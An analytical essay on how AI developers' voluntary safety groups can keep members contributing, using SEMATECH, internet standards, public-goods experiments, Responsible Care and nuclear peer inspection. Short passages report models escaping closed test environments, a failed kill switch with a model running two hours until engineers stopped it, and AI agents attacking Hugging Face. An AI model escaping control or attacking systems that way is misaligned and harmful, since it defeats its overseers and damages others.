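One grant went to the research organisation SecureBio for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. It was a good task to fund because it needed the knowledge of virologists, most of whom don't work for AI companies. Developers can run the finished test on their own models without telling the virologists anything about those models.

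The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, originally ran the fund. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second round's calls for proposals went out in late 2024 and drew more than 100 applications. The researchers then waited about a year for their grants. The change of manager may have caused some of that delay, but reviewing that many technical proposals is slow anyway.

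Meridian's closure also made the fund less independent. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* had stressed that Meridian administered it independently. The Forum, whose board consists of the developers' own employees, now manages grants for research that may embarrass those developers. There is no sign that it avoided potentially awkward subjects, since the second round included some, such as ways to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. A new fund could protect its independence by naming a substitute manager at the start and letting outside reviewers choose the grants.

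Paying for work is most effective when a competent outsider could do it with public information. It doesn't work for reports of a company's own failures, or for deciding whether a proposed test fits into its release process. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the company's partnerships with these government testers were most effective when "technical teams work closely together". This is plausible because testers often need to ask an engineer why a safeguard behaved as it did, though developers like to present their partnerships as successes.

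Commissioned research also takes members' time. Someone has to explain what the company needs, read the results and put them to use. If one specialist at each company spends 40 hours on each of 11 grants, the company needs 440 hours a year, over a third of the time the six fortnightly groups would take. Companies could divide the grants among themselves, so that each follows two or three closely.

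### SEMATECH, where rivals lent their staff

SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, asked its members for staff as well as money. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 as Japanese producers were taking over the market. The US government paid just under half of its roughly $200 million annual budget.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2% of them, and one with $3 billion paid only 0.5%. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from members, and they worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months.

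The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the industry had never before put "quality people" into such a partnership with government. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) pointed out that staff took technical and practical knowledge back to their companies when their loans ended. Members could also consult their own people in Austin during the loans.

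Executives told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, that the technology spread most easily through contact between people. This evidence is limited because GAO relied mainly on interviews with 7 of the 14 members of SEMATECH's technical advisory body, who had helped to run the consortium they were judging. In 1992 GAO's *Federal Research* credited SEMATECH's success to the members' leadership and the active involvement of their senior executives. A senior executive can keep an engineer in Austin for another six months, although her immediate manager would often rather have her back.

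Small companies had more trouble. Executives at firms such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they couldn't afford SEMATECH's dues or spare their best engineers for a year. Even if they had joined, the large members might have decided what SEMATECH worked on. An AI forum that admits smaller developers could have the same problem, and a lower fee wouldn't make it easier for them to spare engineers.

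### Why some chip makers left

After a few years, SEMATECH shifted more of its budget to projects with the companies that make chip-making equipment. This spending rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, out of $233 million, by 1991. LSI Logic and Micron announced their departure in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. AT&T's chip business later reserved the right to leave, which required two years' notice.

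The three companies that left SEMATECH complained that it had moved from developing better chip-making methods to giving grants to equipment companies. The grants may have been good for the industry, since better equipment eventually became available to everyone, but this also made it easier for chip makers to benefit without being members. An AI forum that moves its budget from joint work to outside grants could lose members for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum runs its grants alongside its working groups, so its members haven't had to give up one for the other.

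Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH made its members do more research or just saved them money. Members' research spending should rise if they commit to extra research that benefits the whole industry, and fall if they share results and stop repeating one another's work.

The two economists compared research spending at members and non-members between 1970 and 1993, allowing for firms' ages, lasting differences between firms, and industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership cut a firm's research spending by an amount equal to about 1.4% of its sales. In 1991 the members in their data had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research, roughly $300 million less than they would have spent without SEMATECH. This supports the explanation that members were avoiding duplicated work.

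The estimate covers only six of the 14 members, and companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the comparison missed. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review of the evidence, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, because most of Irwin and Klenow's estimates are around three times their standard error, which would normally be enough to rule out chance. Their results on investment and productivity were too imprecise to be much use.

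Lower spending is good if companies were paying for the same chip experiment twice. It is less clearly good for AI safety, because two companies that test a safeguard separately may catch each other's mistakes. A group could share methods and results but ask each member to keep running its own tests.

Irwin and Klenow also argue that the sharing depended on a minimum contribution, without which each firm would have paid almost nothing and used the others' work. AI forums can easily set a minimum fee, but a minimum for staff is harder because a company can satisfy it by sending someone who isn't busy. A group could instead require each member to produce a particular piece of work, such as one tested set of questions a year.

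### Why internet standards slowed down

The time a document takes also depends on how much money is at stake. Simcoe (2010) studied this at the Internet Engineering Task Force in *Standard Setting Committees*, a draft of an article he published in 2012. The task force is a voluntary body whose committees write technical standards for the internet. Its early members were mainly academic and government researchers, but many companies joined during the 1990s.

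Simcoe measured how commercial each committee was by the share of company addresses on its mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then compared standards with documents that only offer information or describe experiments. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but the task force endorses only the standards, so companies have less reason to fight over the other documents. If standards slow down more than the other documents as the share of company addresses rises, causes that delay both, such as a slow chairman, can't explain the difference.

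In Simcoe's main estimate, each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. The companies' share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. Other estimates range from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point. The highest, which is also the least precise, allows for the chance that authors moved disputed standards into the other category.

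| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra delay for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Standards against other documents | 7.8 | 234 days |
| The same, allowing for drafts that changed category | 12.3 | 369 days |
| Standards against other documents, within individual committees | 5.4 | 162 days |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | 126 days |

The delays probably arose because a standard has winners and losers. A company may save the cost of redesigning its products or earn money from its patents if the committee chooses its technology, so it has good reason to hold out for another round. Delays were longest in areas such as new applications, where the technology was changing fastest. AI developers could likewise hold out for a test that their own models pass easily.

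Simcoe didn't show that the delays were bad for users, since a slower committee may choose a better technology. Companies also weren't assigned to committees at random, although his comparisons make some other explanations for the delays less likely. He suggests that the same conflicts could slow agreement on codes of conduct, which are closer to what AI groups produce, but his data cover only internet standards.

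A delay of 234 days means about 17 more meetings for a group that meets every fortnight. A company with two delegates would spend another 136 hours on the document. The Frontier Model Forum's briefs mostly describe practices and vocabulary, so they should be finished fairly quickly. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would decide which tests developers should pass, so its founders should expect each standard to take much more of their specialists' time.

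Asking academics to write the standards may not save much time. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than other documents. Simcoe attributes this to these authors having less to offer in a compromise. A professor who works on a single standard can't concede a point in one committee in return for support in another, as a company can.

### Ways to organise the work

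A founder can combine several arrangements, though they don't all have the same evidence behind them.

| Arrangement | How it helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Paid staff write drafts and chase replies | The Forum and SEMATECH both used one, but neither case shows its separate effect |
| Staff on loan (secondment) | One person can finish a job without constant interruptions | SEMATECH's executives found it useful; its measured savings come from the whole consortium |
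| Short task groups with an end date | Managers know when they will get people back | Suggestive evidence from SEMATECH |
| Named deputies | The company still takes part when its delegate is busy | Mainly practical reasoning |
| Credit in staff appraisals | The work helps a delegate's career | Weak support from the Swiss survey of security managers |

A secretariat needs funding that lasts more than a year, because good staff won't leave secure jobs for it otherwise. According to the National Academies, William Spencer, who used to run SEMATECH, put stable funding first among his lessons. If members committed their fees for three years, a forum could hire people for three years.

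Lending staff can take less time than attending meetings. A developer that lends one person for six months gives up about 900 hours, compared with 1,248 for attending the six fortnightly groups. If all six members did this each year, the forum would have the equivalent of three full-time specialists. However, someone who works beside rivals' engineers for six months may learn things those rivals wanted to keep secret, so loans are safest for work that uses public models, such as building a benchmark. The employer should also promise not to recall the person early except in a serious emergency, as defined in the contract.

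Short task groups fit with how SEMATECH spent its money. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research funds went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. The Los Angeles Times (1991) concluded from SEMATECH's mixed record that such efforts can succeed if they stay manageable in size and pursue a few feasible goals. Short task groups are a reasonable bet, but this evidence doesn't establish that they work better, because neither source compares short projects with long ones.

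An end date can stop a stalled project from using up time, though it won't settle a dispute between companies. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, an unpublished draft expires after six months unless its authors revise it. In Simcoe's data, 933 of 2,601 proposals (36%) expired. An AI group could easily copy this rule, since specialists probably shouldn't spend another meeting on a draft that nobody cared enough to revise in six months.

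Deputies help most with ordinary absences. If six companies send one delegate each, and each delegate misses a fifth of the meetings, all six companies will be represented at only 26% of meetings. If each delegate has a deputy who can also attend four meetings out of five, the figure rises to 78%. That assumes one's absence doesn't make the other's more likely, which won't be true in an incident if they both work on the same team. So the deputy should come from another team, even if she knows slightly less about the subject.

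The group also has to name deputies early. In NIST's consortium, for example, a replacement can't start until an amendment is signed, and an incident would probably be over by then.

Giving delegates credit for working group work in their appraisals costs almost nothing. The Swiss survey's link between expected rewards and sharing supports this only weakly, because the managers it surveyed weren't AI engineers. But a delegate whose appraisal counts only product releases holds back her own career by attending. Before the annual review, the secretariat could send each delegate's manager a short note listing the drafts the delegate wrote and the problems she helped to fix, without confidential details.

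## Keeping members contributing over the years

A note to a delegate's manager helps her at one appraisal, but the other companies' behavior has more effect on whether her company still sends her in the fifth year. Few people keep working for a group once its other members have stopped. Experiments show how quickly people can stop contributing, and the chemical and nuclear industries have tried very different ways of preventing it.

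### How contributions fall in experiments

In a typical public-goods experiment, four students each receive 20 tokens, which they can later exchange for cash. Each student privately decides how many to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four students, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens but the person who gave it gets back only 0.4. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one gives nothing while the others give everything, the free-rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

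The players then learn what the others gave and play again, often for ten rounds. *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (Ledyard, 1995) found that people usually start by giving 40% to 60% of their tokens and give less as the rounds go on, with many giving nothing by the end.

One explanation for falling contributions is that people gradually learn they do better by not giving. Andreoni (1988) tested this in *Why Free Ride?* by restarting the game without warning after what the players thought was the last round. Contributions jumped back up in groups whose members had stayed together, which learning alone wouldn't explain. In later experiments with more rounds after the restart, contributions then fell again. A relaunch like that of the NIST consortium in May 2026 could produce a similar burst of effort, so a funder couldn't judge much about the third year from a busy first few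 months.

A better explanation is that many people give only if others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would give at each possible average contribution by the other three players. About half gave more when the others gave more, though many of them gave slightly less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing no matter what the others gave. Another 14% gave more as the others' average rose to about half their tokens, then less as it rose further.

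A few free-riders can therefore lead everyone else to contribute less. Suppose a group has six members, and each willing member contributes 100 hours in the first year. After that, each willing member gives the average of what the other five gave the year before. The table shows the hours each willing member gives.

| Year | One member gives nothing | Two members give nothing | One member gives 50 hours every year |
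|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | 64 | 36 | 82 |
| 4 | 51 | 22 | 76 |
| 5 | 41 | 13 | 70 |

With one free-rider, the willing members are giving less than half of their original hours by the fifth year, even though none of them intends to do less than its share. If the sixth company instead gives 50 hours every year, the others' contributions slowly fall towards 50 hours and stay there. So a modest minimum contribution may matter more for its effect on the other members than for the work it produces.

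The result also depends on whom the willing members compare themselves with. If the five active companies form their own task group and compare their effort only with one another's, each sees four others giving 100 hours, and none of them cuts back.

### When players can punish one another

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players punish free-riders. After each round, players saw what each of the others had given and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Many players paid, and they mainly punished those who had given less than average. A selfish player would never do this, because it costs money and the benefit goes mostly to others.

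In groups that stayed together, players contributed an average of about 85% of their tokens with punishment and under 40% without it. With punishment, contributions rose over the rounds instead of falling, and by the last round most players gave everything. Even when the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, so punishers would gain nothing later, players gave nearly 60% with punishment and under 20% without it.

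Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished, so players can contribute more without ending up richer. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Players who could punish earned clearly more than those who couldn't, but only in the 50-round game, where the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep contributions up. This is mildly encouraging for a group that expects to last for years.

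Punishment can also go wrong. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from running the experiment in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished those who gave the most, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment, and contributions rose much less or not at all.

Revenge would be easier between AI developers than in the laboratory, where players didn't know who had punished them. If one of six companies complains about another, the target can probably guess who it was, and the two also compete for customers and staff. A company can also leave the group, while students in an experiment can't. Companies' contributions are also harder to measure than tokens, since a 40-page draft may represent three months of careful testing or an afternoon's work with a chatbot.

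Organisations may also be more selfish than individuals, partly because a manager who wants to be generous has to justify it to a finance department. *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews experiments comparing groups with individuals and finds that groups usually made choices closer to pure self-interest.

Other differences make companies more likely than students to keep contributing. Their work together has no known end date, their delegates get to know one another, and they can choose work that benefits the company doing it. So the experiments are better evidence of which way contributions drift than of how fast. A founder can't use ten rounds played in an afternoon to predict how many years a group will last.

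### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The main US chemical trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. All members had to sign up, but they assessed their own progress, and the association didn't publish each company's results or expel anyone for falling short.

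*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. US law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year, whether or not their owners belong to the association. King and Lenox took the reports of more than 3,000 plants for 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and industry. They could then see which companies were cleaner or dirtier than expected, and how quickly each was improving.

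Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program, polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that peer pressure alone couldn't stop companies from joining for the reputation and leaving the work to others. Because the public judged the whole industry by its worst accidents, a company that polluted heavily had a lot to gain from looking responsible.

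The comparison doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Toxic releases are also only part of what the programme covers. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address the first problem by separating the effect of membership from differences in the kinds of companies that join. They still found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-members' plants between 1988 and 2001.

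In a companion study, though, the same two economists found that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents. The two results fit together fairly well, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore have reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. An AI group without penalties might likewise do well at preventing model theft and badly at reducing dangers that its members' customers never see.

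In the mid-2000s, the association began requiring outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. The effect of this change is less clear. The pollution study ends before it, and the accident study compares members with non-members, so it can't separate the auditors' effect from that of everything else members did. A certificate also shows only that a company has a system for managing hazards, and a company can have an excellent system on paper without reducing its emissions.

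### Inspections at nuclear plants

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded a much stricter group, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company running a commercial nuclear plant in the United States joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could close them all.

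About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant for a couple of weeks. The team includes engineers and managers from other operators, who watch people at work as well as reading their paperwork. INPO then gives the plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. The reports and ratings are confidential, but INPO's head presented the ratings to the operators' chief executives at a private annual meeting. A chief executive whose plant had a poor rating had to sit through this in front of people he had known for years.

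Operators had a financial reason to heed INPO, as well as the wish to avoid embarrassment. Their mutual insurer required INPO membership, and a plant's rating affected its owner's premiums. Unlike a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care, an operator that ignored INPO could therefore expect to pay more for insurance.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO relied heavily on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years, and the plant's owner had promised improvements that didn't last, but INPO couldn't get the problems fixed until the NRC acted. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and its two top executives soon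 left.

The safety record of American reactors improved greatly over INPO's first two decades. It is hard to estimate how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its rules at the same time and every operator belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. Better statistics are available for Responsible Care, while the case for INPO relies on interviews and a plausible account of why executives took it seriously.

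AI developers have some of the conditions that helped INPO, but they lack most of the ones that gave it power over its members.

| Condition at INPO | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every operator belonged | Lacking. xAI, for example, doesn't appear to belong to the Frontier Model Forum |
| Few members, whose leaders knew one another | Present in the Forum |
| A frightening accident that damaged everyone's reputation | Partly present, after the security incidents of 2026 |
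| Similar equipment and broad agreement on good practice | Partly present, though methods change every few months |
| Peers inspected one another on site | Lacking, apart from one exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Chief executives saw a rating of every company | Lacking. The Forum's jailbreak scale rates flaws and not companies |
| Insurance depended on membership | Apparently lacking |
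| Members didn't compete for customers | Lacking |
| A regulator could stop operations | Lacking in the United States for most purposes, present in the European Union |

The incidents did bring the companies closer to the operators' position in 1979. According to *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's monthly news digest, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had got out of closed test environments. In one case an automatic kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Because all four companies had failures, none of them could present the problem as someone else's.

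Some proposals also resembled peer inspection. Elon Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release, Fladgate reports, and Dario Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to companies. Permanent access would allow longer scrutiny than INPO's two-week visits. But an outside evaluator can't offer the advice of someone who runs a similar system, and outside evaluation has no equivalent of the chief executives' meeting.

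A forum could copy that meeting with little effort. Once a year, the secretariat could privately show the six chief executives what each company had contributed and which of its promises it had kept. The companies' lawyers would need to check the material, but a count of drafts and reports contains nothing about prices or releases. The chief executives who saw it could also overrule a manager who wants her specialist back from the forum.

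### The White House accord

Pressure on American developers in late 2026 came mainly from the White House. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to give staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into computer systems, to accept independent assessment, and to have a board-level committee review progress.

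The signatories only partly overlap with the Frontier Model Forum's members. Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum but didn't sign, and two of the signatories, Nvidia and xAI, don't appear to be members. The accord therefore drew in a developer that the existing safety groups had failed to attract, perhaps because it required little joint work and came with an invitation from the president.

At first the accord had no dates or penalties. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed with the whole approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

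The dates came on 3 December, when members of the White House's AI task force met the companies. CNA reports what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for introducing controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter |
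| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The White House's wording is firmer for some of these than for others. It says the companies "committed to" the minimum standards but only "will aim to" hold the committee meeting. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the agreement nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. Both descriptions seem right. The meeting produced public dates, and a company that misses one has to explain itself, which it would not have to do if it had only promised to be careful.

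It is less certain how long the task force will keep watching. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days run from that date, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has also asked a council of scientific advisers to assess AI risks in cybersecurity, in biology, and in the control and accountability of models, and its future may depend partly on their findings.

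The task force's leadership could make the accord partly enforceable. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated some broken public promises as deception. A company that advertised an audit it never commissioned might therefore face an FTC case. But such a case would take much longer than the accord's timetable allows, and the FTC's chairman is openly suspicious of the developers' request for a competition-law exemption.

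The threat of government regulation also looks weak. Nuclear operators cooperated with INPO partly because they knew what the NRC could do. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and called safety warnings a "hoax" at the United Nations in September, and Congress is at an impasse, according to Fladgate. A developer that neglects the accord may therefore have more to fear from private lawsuits than from regulators. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a warning to investors in Anthropic's share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts and investors could eventually put pressure on AI developers as the mutual insurer did on nuclear operators, though neither has yet asked whether a developer contributes to a working group.

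The companies carry out the accord separately, but it creates useful work for a group. Each company may hire a different auditor, and the auditors will probably check different things in different ways. If the Forum's members agreed on what an audit should cover, each would save time and could show its board a recognised standard. They would have to agree soon, since the auditors should be in place by the end of December. It would also help to include what a company tells other developers after an incident, which an auditor hired to look at internal controls may otherwise ignore.

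### The European code and its signatories

European law puts more pressure on developers than the accord does. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models to document them, and adds duties for the most powerful models, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act.

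By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law. The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the Commission's AI Office, where they can discuss how to apply the code and comment on planned guidance.

A developer that leaves this group by giving up the code loses a familiar way of proving that it obeys the law and can expect more questions from the Commission, whereas one that leaves the Frontier Model Forum escapes its obligations there. The law also lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases order it to withdraw a model. The power to fine was due to start in August 2026. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or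 about 600 times the average Forum member's fee.

The threat of fines makes companies comply, but not necessarily contribute. A signatory can meet every duty in the code and say nothing at the taskforce's meetings, and it may prefer silence when the chair works for the AI Office, which can fine it. An engineer who might describe a near miss to peers at a competitor would probably hesitate to do so in front of the regulator. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots avoided this problem by having them report to NASA instead of the regulator. A working group that wants frank reports should likewise meet separately from the taskforce.

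Indirect legal backing may therefore help a group more. The Forum's members could agree on a test and offer it to the AI Office as good practice. A company that helped write the test would know in advance what the regulator might expect, so it would have a practical reason to send someone who understands the subject.

### Can the planned Standards Authority discipline anyone?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is an attempt to give self-regulation in the United States more force. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the talks to before Amodei's essay of 12 September, so the three companies had started talking before the public calls for a slowdown.

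As of December 2026, there is no good evidence that the Authority has launched. The claims that it has launched come from weak sources, and the companies don't appear to have confirmed them. The most detailed reporting dates from September, and the Authority seems to have no formal members yet, only the three companies planning it.

According to 李, the planners had listed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR. They hadn't yet approached some of the candidates. They expected the Authority to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. They disagreed about whether it should test models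 itself, since a government centre already does some of that work but may lack the resources to do all of it.

Under the accord's timetable, the companies will hire auditors before the Authority can accredit any. The Authority's founders will then have to approve the auditors they already use or pay for new ones, and they will be tempted to approve the ones they have.

Stan notes that the reports don't set out what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. The Authority's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. FINRA can inspect a firm, fine it, suspend it or expel it, and it publishes its disciplinary decisions. But US law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong, so a broker that FINRA expels has to close that business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange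 Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

The Authority would copy FINRA's tasks without the legal requirement that makes brokers obey, so an AI developer it expelled could release its next model the following morning. The companies seem to have understood this, because they first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order for one, dropped the idea after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves.

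Customers could help by buying models only from developers in good standing. If large companies, insurers or government departments did this, expulsion would cost a developer money. It would also give the Authority more power than its critics would like. Some people in the industry already worry that it could shut out developers of open models, 李 reports. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and suggested that companies and politicians sometimes set up new bodies to be seen responding to a risk. That suspicion is reasonable. Before the Authority recruits anyone else, its founders could answer it by publishing what the Authority is allowed to do to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

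### Do penalties drive members away?

The usual objection to penalties is that a member of a voluntary group can leave, so a penalty can never cost it more than membership is worth. Suppose membership is worth $3 million a year to a company, and its share of the work costs $2 million. If the group insists on the work, the company will probably do it, because it still gains $1 million by staying. If membership is worth only $1 million, staying is worthwhile only if the company free-rides, and the same demand will make it leave.

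When an idle member leaves, the group loses a fee and a famous name but very little work. The loss can still be serious because it may lead other members to leave. A secretariat may reasonably decide to keep an idle member rather than risk it becoming a hostile former member.

However, idle members also harm a group, as the falling hours in the six-member example show, and the experiments suggest that people come to prefer groups with penalties. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), players chose before each of 30 rounds between a group where they could punish one another and a group where they couldn't. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the end more than 90% were in it, because contributions there were high while those in the other group had collapsed. Players could switch for free and with nobody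 watching, so companies would probably take much longer to change their minds.

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Lenox and Nash (2003) compared several trade associations' environmental programmes and found that those without real penalties tended to attract the dirtier companies. The exception was the forest and paper industry's programme, which expelled members that failed to comply. Penalties may have deterred some companies from joining, but mostly those that would have damaged the programme's reputation. Weak rules also don't guarantee that members will stay. Banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance after it had loosened its rules.

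The objection is a good argument against harsh penalties for a first lapse, but not against having any. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how villagers manage shared pastures, forests and irrigation for generations without destroying them. In the arrangements that lasted, a first offence usually brought a small penalty, and repeated offences brought larger ones. In some Japanese villages, the guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common forest could demand cash and sake. The penalty was small, but offenders learned from it that someone had noticed, and the other villagers were reassured that they weren't the only ones keeping the rules.

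### Responding in steps

An AI safety working group could use the four steps below. The suggested periods are for a group that meets at least monthly, and a group that meets quarterly should allow more time.

| Step | When | What happens | What the member loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reminder | After three months without a contribution | The convenor calls the delegate, then writes to a senior executive | Nothing |
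| Published record | Every year, for all members | The annual report lists what each company contributed | Some reputation, if its entry is empty |
| Loss of access | After a year without a contribution | The member stops receiving routine reports | Useful information |
| Expulsion | After two years, or after a serious breach | An outside panel gives its view and the members vote | Its seat and the use of the group's name |

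The first reminder should be a question, because the delegate may be on leave, working on an incident or waiting for her company's lawyers. Mild disapproval can work for a while. In *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) let players send one another disapproval points that took away no money. At first, contributions rose about as much as with fines, but the effect faded over the rounds. A company that has ignored two reminders will probably ignore a third, so the secretariat should move to the next step.

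The record of members' contributions works best if it covers every member and appears on a fixed date, so that publishing it doesn't single anyone out. It should count finished work, such as a tested set of questions or a reviewed draft, because companies could easily inflate a count of hours or comments. Members should agree to it when they join. A company that fears an empty entry has a reason to finish something before the publication date. The record would also let outsiders check things they can now only guess at, such as whether Meta took part in the Forum's jailbreak framework.

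For confidential work, the group might publish only whether each member met the minimum, and show the details to the chief executives. If the members refuse even that, the secretariat can take it as a sign that they don't intend to contribute much.

Loss of access is the strongest penalty that still leaves the company in the group, but some benefits are safer to withhold than others. The group can withhold early drafts, research summaries and a vote on next year's work. It should keep sending warnings about attacks in progress and about flaws in the member's own models, for the same reason it might warn a former member. The member gets everything back once it delivers one agreed piece of work.

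Expulsion will be rare in a group of six. The remaining companies still have to do the expelled member's work, but that member can no longer use the group's name as cover, as the more polluting members of Responsible Care could. Competitors shouldn't decide alone that a rival has failed, because the rival will doubt their motives and may sue. A panel of outsiders can establish what happened before the members vote. Some breaches, such as passing a competitor's confidential report to a sales team, justify going straight to this stage.

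If the largest member has stopped contributing, the group should apply the steps to that company first. This is risky, because a founder that pays a sixth of the budget can threaten to take its money elsewhere. But the smaller members will be watching, and if the secretariat excuses the company with the most specialists, it will have trouble asking the others for anything.
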